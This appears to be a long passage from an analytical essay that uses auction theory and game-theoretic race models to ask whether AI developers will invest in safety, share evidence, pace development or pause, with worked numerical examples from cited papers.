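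Unlike bidders in these auctions, a developer also takes risks on behalf of others. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested such decisions in eight experiments with about 1,500 people, including AI researchers who responded to hypothetical scenarios. Group members shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could make an event happen. People usually acted too often, relying on their own evidence even when others might know more. Fear of sole responsibility for a bad outcome held some of them back, but it reduced the problem only when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

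Language models make the mistake too. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five models bid in simulated auctions and told each to maximise its expected profit. When each bidder knew what the object was worth to it, the one reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, bid almost perfectly. In common-value auctions where the winner pays its own bid, its bids were off by 30 percent, compared with 48 percent for people. GPT-4o's average loss when it won such an auction grew from 2.54 with four bidders to 5.55 with seven, and no winner in the seven-bidder auctions made a profit. All five models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. Still, GPT-5-mini's results suggest that a bidder can be good at working out its own best bid but worse at allowing for what its rivals know.

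## Does publishing safety evidence lead rivals to invest more in safety?

Developers would have less need to guess what their rivals know if the rivals published their test results. Auction theory has a result about publishing evidence, the linkage principle from Milgrom and Weber's model. It holds that a seller raises the expected price by tying it to more evidence related to the bidders' signals. A seller can do this by publishing an expert appraisal or by choosing a type of auction in which the price depends on what the losing bidders know.

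### Why evidence raises the average price

Suppose an object is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing. Two bidders in a second-price auction each run a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. In equilibrium, each bids what the object would be worth on average if the other had the same test result, which is $94 after a favourable result and $6 after an unfavourable one. The price averages about $36 and the object's value averages $50, so the bidders together gain about $14. All of this gain comes from cases where their results differ, because the bidder with the favourable result then pays $6 for an object worth $50 on average.

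Now suppose the seller runs another test of the same accuracy and publishes the result.

| What the seller publishes | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.90 |
| A favourable result | $60.80 |
| An unfavourable result | $14.10 |
| Whichever result it gets | $37.40 |

A seller who always publishes earns about $1.50 more on average, even though bad news cuts the price by more than half. The gain comes from the cases in which the bidders disagree. The pessimist sets the price, and it bids as if the other bidder were pessimistic too. The seller's test would be favourable only 24 percent of the time if both were pessimists, but it is favourable half the time when one is an optimist, so publishing raises the pessimist's bid more often than the pessimist had allowed for. The optimist still wins but pays about $11 on average instead of $6, so it profits less from its private good news.

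The same reasoning gives a ranking of the common types of auction by average price. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the price doesn't depend on anyone else's signal. In a second-price auction it depends on the runner-up's signal. In an ascending auction with three or more bidders, it also depends on the signals of those who dropped out earlier. Milgrom and Weber prove that, if bidders are neutral towards risk, the ascending auction's average price is at least as high as the second-price auction's, which is at least as high as the first-price auction's. If bidders dislike risk, either the first-price or the second-price auction may have the higher average price.

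Publishing everything also earns a seller at least as much on average as any selective policy. If a seller publishes only favourable results and the bidders know it, they assume that unpublished results are unfavourable, and the average price in the example is still $37.40. If they don't make that assumption, the seller earns about $40 at their expense. The theorem therefore requires bidders to know the seller's policy and to trust its reports. Milgrom and Weber suggest that a buyer's right to redress or an auction house's reputation might secure that trust. Outside audits might do the same for AI developers.

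### From prices to safety budgets

The linkage principle doesn't show that published evidence raises safety spending. In the example, publication leaves the object's average value at $50 and moves money from the bidders to the seller. A developer that buys a safety measure isn't bidding in an auction, so rivals' evidence doesn't raise the price it pays.

Published evidence can still bring developers' valuations closer together. Take the earlier measure, worth *x* + 0.5*y* to A and *y* + 0.5*x* to B, where *x* and *y* are A's and B's unrelated signals between 0 and 100. Suppose A's signal is 80 and B's is 20. Before they publish, each assumes the other's signal is 50, so the measure is worth 105 to A and 45 to B. Once both publish, it is worth 90 to A and 60 to B. The gap halves from 60 to 30, and the average stays at 75.

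Publication spreads cheap safety measures but can stop developers from buying expensive ones. If a measure costs 50 points, only A buys it before publication and both developers buy it afterwards. If it costs 100, A buys it before publication and neither does afterwards. Dropping an expensive measure may be sensible for A, but outsiders lose the protection it would have given them.

Milgrom and Weber face a similar problem when a seller sets a minimum price, because bad news then leads some bidders not to bid. Their theorem still holds if the seller adjusts the minimum after each report so that the same bidders take part. The cost of a safety measure is like a minimum price that stays the same after bad news.

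The effect also depends on whether the evidence is about the danger or the safeguard. Suppose a developer expects a system to cause 200 points of harm and a safeguard to prevent half of it, so the safeguard is worth 100 points. A rival then reports that an attacker got past the same safeguard. The developer raises its estimate of the harm to 300 points but now expects the safeguard to prevent only a quarter of it. The safeguard's worth falls to 75 points, even though the expected harm has grown. The developer may spend more on safety in total, but only if it can find something that works better.

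Published evidence can also activate commitments that developers have already written, such as Anthropic's rule for when competitors are careful. Evidence that a rival's safeguards are weak could instead let OpenAI use its exception for when rivals are careless.

### Where the linkage principle fails

The linkage principle can fail when a seller has several units to sell. Perry and Reny (1997), in *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions*, give a counterexample with two bidders and two units. Anderson and Holmberg (2023), in *Multi-Unit Auctions with Uncertain Supply and Single-Unit Demand*, find that openness can still raise the seller's revenue when each bidder wants only one unit. A market in which several developers can all buy the same safeguard is more like these auctions than a single-object auction, so the single-object theorem is a weak guide to it.

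Auctions can also fail when bidders' information determines whether a project goes ahead. Axelson and Makarov (2015, *Informational Black Holes in Auctions*) model an entrepreneur who auctions the right to finance a new project. Each investor has a private signal about whether the project is good, and the winner decides whether to start it. With many investors, the winner's curse keeps all but the most optimistic from bidding, so the others' information is lost. The share that stays out grows with the number of investors, so the decision can be wrong even when their combined signals would reveal whether the project is good.

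Uncertainty can help in this model by keeping investors who doubt the project interested. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of returning $3 million. An investor who had to commit now would expect to lose $100,000. If decisive news will arrive before the money is due, the right to finance the project is worth $600,000 on average, because the investor can walk away after bad news. Axelson and Makarov find that an entrepreneur often does better by holding the auction before the news comes out, since more investors then bid and their bids reveal more information. Under the linkage principle, the entrepreneur should instead wait for the news.

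If an early published test makes a new safety method look poor, developers that were mildly hopeful about it may drop it without running their own trials, so nobody learns what those trials would have shown. Axelson and Makarov find that joint bids can reduce a similar problem by softening the winner's curse, which suggests that developers might do better to test doubtful methods together. Openness also has a drawback in the investment race that Bobtcheff and colleagues study, where firms that learn faster invest sooner.

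### Spending as evidence

A developer can also reveal what it knows by investing in safety where its rivals can see. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) examines how a leader who has reasons to mislead others can still persuade rational people to follow. One way is to lead by example. A leader who wants others to work hard will call the work worthwhile whether or not it is, so doing the work first is more convincing because it takes effort.

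Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) give a simple version in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*. Two players each have one unit of money, which they can keep or contribute to a joint project. Every unit contributed pays both players the same return, equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5. The table shows who contributes in equilibrium.

| Return to each player | Both know the return | Only the leader knows, and the players choose at the same time | Only the leader knows, and it visibly chooses first |
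|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 0.75 | Neither | Neither | Both |
| 1.5 | Both | Leader only | Both |

When the leader visibly goes first, the follower can work out that the leader would never contribute at a return of 0. A contribution therefore means that the return is 0.75 or 1.5, which averages 1.125, so the follower contributes too. The leader expects this, so it contributes at a return of 0.75. It gets back 1.5 units from the two contributions, compared with 1 if it keeps its money.

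At that return, publishing the evidence would reduce investment. If the follower knew the return was 0.75, neither it nor the leader would invest its unit, although both are better off when both invest. When a developer visibly buys a safety measure, its rival learns that the measure is worth something but not exactly how much. That uncertainty helps sustain investment when each developer would rather leave the spending to the other.

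Potters and colleagues tested the model on 192 students, who played 18 rounds with changing partners. When only the leader knew the return on contributing, contributions were about 50 percent higher if the follower could see the leader's choice. At the middle return, 75 percent of leaders contributed if the follower could see them and 15 percent if not. Followers copied a contribution 81 percent of the time and a refusal 92 percent of the time. When both players knew the return, letting the follower see the leader's choice made no difference to total contributions. The leaders' influence therefore seems to have come from what their choices revealed about the return.

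Other evidence is less favourable to that explanation. *Leadership in Teams* reports an experiment on Hermalin's ideas in which followers responded to a leader's effort more out of reciprocity than because of the information it conveyed. A leader who gave up part of its payoff could signal truthfully, at least in some conditions. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, object that Hermalin leaves out a leader's power to inspire. Reciprocity and inspiration probably matter less between rival companies than within a team, so a company that leads on safety would probably influence its rivals mainly through signalling.

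In a race, visible safety spending is most persuasive to rivals when the spender gains little from slowing them down. Suppose that in the game above, the follower's contribution also slows it down and so gives the leader an extra 1.2 units. A leader that knew the project was worthless would then still spend 1 unit to get the follower to contribute. If leaders contributed regardless of what they knew, the follower would learn nothing from their spending. It would expect the average return of 0.75 and would not contribute.

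Followers may also cut back because the leader has already done some of the work. Hermalin's model leaves out this effect, and Potters and colleagues note that adding it will often make total contributions smaller when the leader goes first. Followers are most likely to cut back on safety research that any developer can use, where one developer's work replaces another's.

### What happens when rivals learn who is ahead

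Evidence about how powerful a developer's systems are, or will soon be, can change a rival's safety choice without changing anyone's view of the danger.

Suppose two teams compete in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, where the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it then learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1, because a rival so close behind could easily overtake it. If it learns instead that its rival's capability is 0.5, it chooses complete safety.

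Which effect is larger depends on the race. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which Bova and colleagues partly restate.

| | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Each team knows both | 42% | 42% |

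Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little from a small cut in safety. In the left-hand race, cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise such a team's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent but lower its chance of winning without a disaster from 50 to 49 percent. Real developers know a good deal about their own capability, so the practical choice is between the lower two rows.

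*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this race. Team 1 wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *k* is a team's capability minus its safety level and *m* is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the original race.

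In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, making capabilities public raises the danger when *m*, the decisiveness of a lead, is above 6 and lowers it when *m* is below 6. Teams that know they are close cut safety severely if a tiny lead wins the race. If luck matters more, cutting safety gains them less, and both quickly become more careful. Teams that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies the same analysis to AI and concludes that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only in highly decisive races.

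In another version of the model, the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each team then receives less of the benefit of its own safety and chooses a lower level. In a highly decisive race with the same enmity and range of capabilities, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's safety counts and 0.44 if both teams' safety counts equally.

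Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that it was closely matched with the United States, which put its first satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Most countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. In the fourth case, Soviet leaders boasted of a large missile force, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

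The cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because each has other explanations. The missile race also involved a bluff, so it supports disclosure that rivals can check more than openness in general.

How decisive a lead is can change as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see that more effort would bring a bomb sooner. On this view, AI developers could share information about capabilities fairly safely while several of them sell similar products and a few weeks' lead means little. Sharing would become more dangerous if a small lead in automated AI research could grow into a permanent one. Developers' beliefs matter as much as the facts, because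 a company that wrongly thinks a small lead is decisive will cut safety anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the danger in this way.

### Which evidence to publish

These results favour publishing evidence about dangers, failed safeguards and methods that work, especially if outsiders can check it and the developer has promised in advance to publish bad results as well as good ones. Such evidence won't always raise spending on a particular measure, but it leads developers to spend less on measures that fail. The case for publishing capabilities is strongest when one developer is far ahead or small leads matter little, and weakest in a close race that a small lead would decide.

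Many safety tests produce both kinds of evidence. When OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, rivals learned that such systems need stronger safeguards, but also how far OpenAI had progressed. A developer could reveal less about its progress by publishing its methods and the flaws it found while giving the detailed scores to an outside auditor, who would report whether the safeguards were adequate. But rivals would then find it harder to judge how far the results applied to their own systems.

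Publishing capabilities may also make agreements easier. Bova and colleagues find that developers who know one another's capabilities will often accept a wider range of pledges to donate part of an AI windfall, and that firms rarely want to withdraw from earlier pledges. When capabilities are secret, developers can race against a rival's lead that doesn't exist, as the United States did with Soviet missiles. This risk is greater when companies keep their strongest models in-house.

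## Can two developers keep each other at a safe pace without a regulator?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they show that profit-seeking rivals can sometimes slow down without an enforceable agreement, because each has a reason to do so as long as the other does.

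### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can see how capable the other's systems are. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold, the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises by *g* units a year whatever the firms do. Since *g* is less than 1, a firm that stays at full speed eventually passes the threshold.

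The hazard of a disaster depends only on the capability of the more capable firm. It is zero up to the threshold and positive above it, and it may grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller proportion β. Both firms' profits therefore grow if they advance together.

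Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they have overshot the threshold by a moderate distance, they pause until it catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races to draw level, and the leader waits if waiting is in its interest.

Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, so profits grow by 4 percent a year when both firms race. Let *g* be 0.5, and let the firms discount future profits at 5 percent a year. If both pace, profits grow by 2 percent a year without danger, and the future stream is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 times current annual profits. If both race, the hazard *h* works like extra discounting, because a firm earns next year's profits only if no disaster comes first. The stream is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.04 + *h*) times current annual profits. Pacing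 is worth at least as much as racing if *h* is 0.02 or more.

The condition is that *r* − *g*(α − β) is no larger than *r* − (α − β) + *h*. The discount rate *r* cancels, leaving *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing, here 2 points a year.

This calculation assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, *h* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to the firm. It is an average of the hazards along the race, weighted toward the years that contribute more to the firm's value.

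A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is 5 percent in the example. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint racing, in years of current profits | Value of joint pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50 | 33 | Racing only |
| 3% a year | 25 | 33 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% a year | 14 | 33 | Pacing only |

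Below 2 percent, no understanding to keep a safe pace can last. A firm that races stays at least level with its rival whatever the rival does, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced, which is more than it would earn at a safe pace.

### Why racing persists when both firms would rather pace

With a hazard of 3 percent, racing is an equilibrium even though each firm would be worth a third more if both paced. Suppose developer A is slightly ahead, right at the threshold, and expects developer B to race whatever A does. If A slows to the speed of the threshold, its profits grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly, because it gains half a unit less capability and each unit raises profits by 10 percent. In return, A avoids a hazard of 3 percent, which is less than the growth it gives up, and avoids it only until B catches up and B's system determines the hazard. A therefore races,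 and B has no reason to do otherwise.

If B would also slow down once it caught up, A would get back 3 of those 5 points, because B's capability would also grow by half a unit less each year. By slowing down, A would then lose 2 points of growth and avoid a hazard of 3 percent. The two equilibria differ only in what each firm expects the other to do.

Above 5 percent, a leader at the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did, so a plan to race in all circumstances no longer makes sense.

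These equilibria need no memory, since each firm looks only at the current capabilities and the threshold. Each firm could also pace while threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, the same condition as before. But threats can support other bargains too. If the hazard in the example is a constant 3 percent, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Two firms that cooperate successfully may therefore choose more danger than pacing involves.

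The firms also have to pause early enough. With a hazard of 3 percent, two firms that have raced past the threshold would pause only if the threshold could catch up with them within about 6.4 years. If the wait were longer, they would lose too much growth and face the danger for too long, so they would keep racing. In the example, the wait reaches that limit after the firms have raced beyond the threshold for about 6.4 years.

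### Safety progress, impatience and hidden systems

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2.5 percent, and pacing becomes the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 3 percent. When the hazard grows in proportion to how far AI is past the threshold, however, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as AI, because AI then barely outpaces the threshold even in a race.

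The firms in this model can invest in safety only by slowing down. Real developers can also pay for research that raises *g*, though the spillover effect would tempt each to leave that work to the other.

Impatience makes pacing harder to sustain if the hazard grows as the race goes on. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and each year of racing adds a tenth of a percentage point. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the effective hazard is about 2.2 percent, just enough to sustain pacing. At 10 percent, it is about 1.2 percent and the firms can only race, because they care less about the later, more dangerous years. A developer that needs to impress investors this year is like a firm with the higher discount rate.

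Companies often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this by assuming that each new system stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can then cheat by speeding up in secret, and by the time its rival notices and starts to race, the cheater has a lasting lead.

Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is further above the lower cutoff. In the example, the longest lag is about 13 months for a hazard of 2.1 percent, five and a half years for 2.5 percent and nearly 12 years for 3 percent. At 5 percent or more, pacing survives any lag. Profits at AI companies may respond to capability much faster than in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, so the 13 months would become about six weeks.

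Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting evaluators from an organisation such as METR work inside the company. The calculation also assumes that a hidden system isn't dangerous until it is released. If it could cause a disaster while still inside the company, secrecy would hide part of the danger as well as the cheating.

### If stopping is permanent

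In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh change two assumptions. First, a firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. Second, the danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, while both keep earning from their existing systems.

With the same α and β, if the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20 percent, the firms would maximise their joint profits by stopping when the hazard reached 4 percent, after about seven years. In equilibrium, each firm ignores the harm its progress does to its rival's profits, so they continue until the hazard reaches 10 percent, after about 11 and a half years. The chance of a disaster before they stop is then 36 percent, rather than 14 percent.

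The two firms do stop there without any agreement. Beyond that point, a firm would gain nothing by continuing, even if its rival had stopped for good, so each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too.

That reasoning holds only if each firm notices quickly when the other stops. If noticing takes long enough, a firm that stops alone falls behind while the danger continues, and there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With α and β as before and a constant hazard of 12 percent, that equilibrium exists only if noticing takes more than 16 years on average. If firms discounted the future ten times as heavily, the threshold would be about a year and a half. When firms notice sooner than the threshold, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may hold out for a while.

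Doubt about the rival does more damage than delay does. Suppose each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. The table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is reasonable, again with a hazard of 12 percent.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Confidence needed to stop first | Confidence needed to stop together on a known date |
|---|---|---|
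| Ten years | 71% | 59% |
| One year | 26% | 90% |

If news of a rival's stop takes a year to arrive and each firm is less than 26 percent confident that its rival is reasonable, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. Faster news makes it easier to go first, because a reasonable rival follows sooner. But it undermines a joint stop on an agreed date, because each firm loses little by waiting to check that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that when trust is moderate, better monitoring can rule out a joint stop before it is good enough to make either firm willing to go first.

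The results also depend on whether the danger ends when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm bears that danger whether or not it stops, so it has a reason to stop only if continuing would increase the danger. A severe but constant danger would not end the race, and a higher level of danger could even prolong it, because the firms would have less of a future to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing systems also remain dangerous, but pausing still helps because the safety threshold catches up.

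### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its game, two rivals can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. Suppose the first to deploy gains 25 points, minus 10 for deployment, and the other gains nothing. AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each rival loses 100 points if there is a disaster.

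Deploying first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10, while letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each developer therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a loss from doing so. The paper calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region".

In the example, a rival prefers going first whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5 points, but deployment has a positive expected return only above 37.5. If a disaster means a loss of 200 points instead of 100, the first threshold stays the same, because both developers share the loss whoever goes first, while the second rises to 62.5. A worse disaster thus widens the suicide region without making either developer more willing to wait.

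This result depends on what a rival expects to happen if it waits. If neither deploys, both get 0, so a rival that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too (0 rather than −10). The payoffs alone would allow either mutual restraint or a rush, as in the middle region of the pacing model. *Strategic Preemption* finds only the rush because it examines a race already under way and assumes the other side will accelerate. Under that assumption, a rival gains nothing from patience because it can't slow the other side by waiting.

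The paper also shows that distrust of a rival's safety can speed a developer up. If a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance, going first reduces the chance of disaster. The minimum value at which the developer will deploy AGI then falls from 12.5 points to 6.25. If a disaster would mean losing 200 points, the developer will deploy AGI of any value. The developers who worry most about catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

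If the rivals shared the prize, with the second receiving 40 percent of AGI's value, neither would deploy until AGI was worth 62.5 points, the level at which deployment benefits the two of them combined. A deposit that the first to deploy might forfeit could have the same effect, but it would have to be 200 points, twice one rival's loss from a disaster. According to the paper, nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe, although smaller deposits would help.

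Monitoring has mixed effects on safety. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to wait, but a rival that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

### A moratorium that serves each side's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states competing to build superintelligence, and their answer lies between the other two. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while a state that races moves faster but has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system if it wins. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

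Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. In the least uncertain case that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. It therefore gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) on average, where *C* is how bad loss of control is relative to how good a safe win is. If both pause, each gets 0.5 on average. Pausing is therefore the better reply to a pausing rival if *C* is above about 1.6, but the better reply to a racing rival only if *C* is above about 8.9.

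The table compares equal states with a pair in which the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (safe win = 1) | Equal states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the states are equal, the same three regions appear as in the pacing model. Roussel and colleagues call the middle one a world of trust, because both states prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to pause. In the unequal case with a cost of 3, neither state's choice depends on the other's. The leader pauses for safety because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard takes the risk of sprinting because it sees no other chance to win.

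A smaller winner's advantage makes a moratorium easier. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the lower cutoff for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the model's uncertainty parameter has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues interpret this parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always succeeds, so the parameter measures how little a lead affects who wins.

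They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes expert statements, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but the cutoffs depend on how bad a government thinks a disaster would be compared with winning, which the evidence doesn't measure.

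### The assumptions behind the different answers

The models disagree mostly about what a joint slowdown costs, whether a rival can respond to it and what second place is worth.

| Model | Cost of slowing down together | Can a rival respond? | What the rival in second place gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Slower profit growth | Yes, at any time | Lower but continuing profits |
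| *Racing to Ruin* | All further growth | Yes, once, by stopping | Lower but continuing profits |
| *Strategic Preemption* | Not considered | No | Little or nothing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Nothing | No | Anything from nothing to the full prize |

The states in Roussel and colleagues' model can reach a moratorium without being able to respond to each other, partly because one of them still gets superintelligence after a joint pause, safely and with no loss from waiting. If the delay cut the value of superintelligence by 30 percent, the lower cutoff for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. A permanent ban would remove that value altogether, so it would need a much higher perceived cost.

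In the pacing model, a firm loses something by slowing down, but it can see whether its rival has slowed too and speed up again if not. This describes companies that sell competing products year after year better than a model with a single irreversible choice does. *Racing to Ruin* falls between these two kinds of model because each firm can respond, but only once. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume development after stopping, the threat of resuming could sustain an earlier and safer stop, but it could also sustain races that go beyond the limit in their main model.

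Stronger rivalry does not by itself rule out pacing. Suppose α rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and β from 0.06 to 0.16, so that profits depend more on who is ahead while joint progress is worth the same. Pacing is still possible at hazards of 2 percent or more, but racing also remains an equilibrium at hazards up to 10 percent, rather than 5. At a hazard of 3 percent, the longest lag at which pacing is possible falls from nearly 12 years to under four. Developers therefore need more confidence in each other and a better view of each other's unreleased systems as the market comes closer to winner-take-all.

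All four models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption* argues that its main result would hold with more, and the argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop when they see others stop also extends to more firms. Pacing is more fragile because the most advanced system determines the hazard, so a third developer that raced could undo the restraint of the other two. But the firms in the pacing model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

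## How much does one developer's pledge achieve compared with a rule for all?

The firms in those models restrain each other by watching and responding. A developer could instead make a unilateral or conditional commitment in advance, or support a common rule.

### When one firm's pledge slows the others

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm convincingly commits to a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that all the firms may end up better off. The paper's abstract says more cautiously that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

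The crude budget model used earlier, in which two firms each spend a third of their budgets on speed, shows how one firm's restraint can lead its rival to hold back too. Suppose A commits to spending only 28 percent. B is now more likely to win, so it has less to gain from extra speed and more to lose from an unsafe system, and it cuts its own speed spending to 32 percent. A's chance of winning safely rises from 33.3 to 33.7 percent and B's rises to 36.3, so the pledge helps B more than A. A also has to convince B that it will keep the pledge, because once B has slowed, A would do better to return to 33 percent.

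Fudenberg and Koh find a stronger response when a firm visibly and permanently stops. In one of their examples, if two firms stop together, they do so after 4.3 years, taking the model's unit of time as a year. If one stops after two years, the other's best response is to stop after 2.6 years, because it already holds most of the market and the danger keeps growing. Stopping first can even be in a firm's own interest, but only if small leads matter a lot. It is in this example, where a one-year lead gives a firm 7.4 times its rival's market share. When a one-year lead gives only 2.7 times the rival's share, the firms stop together.

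### One restrained lab out of three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan models three labs during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, chooses a constant share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each dangerous level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

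Gan takes two starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan uses these figures as a scenario, not a forecast.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
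| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at each rival | About 20 months at each rival | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximises the labs' joint value, without counting harm to anyone else. It almost halts capability research at first. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months the 0.06 percent of compute left for capability research is more than a lab's entire original supply.

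If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, it achieves 27 percent of the rule's reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Gan assigns a third of the industry's hazard to each lab, so the figures imply that about four fifths of the fall in cumulative hazard comes from the restrained lab's own systems and the rest from its rivals' slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's progress creates danger, so a lab that stopped alone would have to rely entirely on its rival's response.

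### Why rivals respond differently in the two models

In Gan's model, each lab has a base value that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the winner of the race also gets a prize. If lab A slows down, lab B's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half. Speed then becomes more rewarding for B, because a head start changes the odds most when they are near even. But B also has more to lose from a catastrophe, so caution becomes more valuable too.

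If the base value is zero, the second consideration always outweighs the first and B slows down, as in the crude budget model, where a loser gets nothing. If the base value is large, B speeds up. For small changes in an even race among *N* labs, Gan shows that rivals slow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the base value. This condition always holds for two labs. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the base value, and with five, more than 15 times.

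Gan sets the prize at exactly three times the base value, so a small act of restraint by one lab has no effect on the others. Drastic restraint practically removes that lab from the race, so the other two slow down, but they still compete with each other. In the two-firm examples, the firm that carries on has no competitor left.

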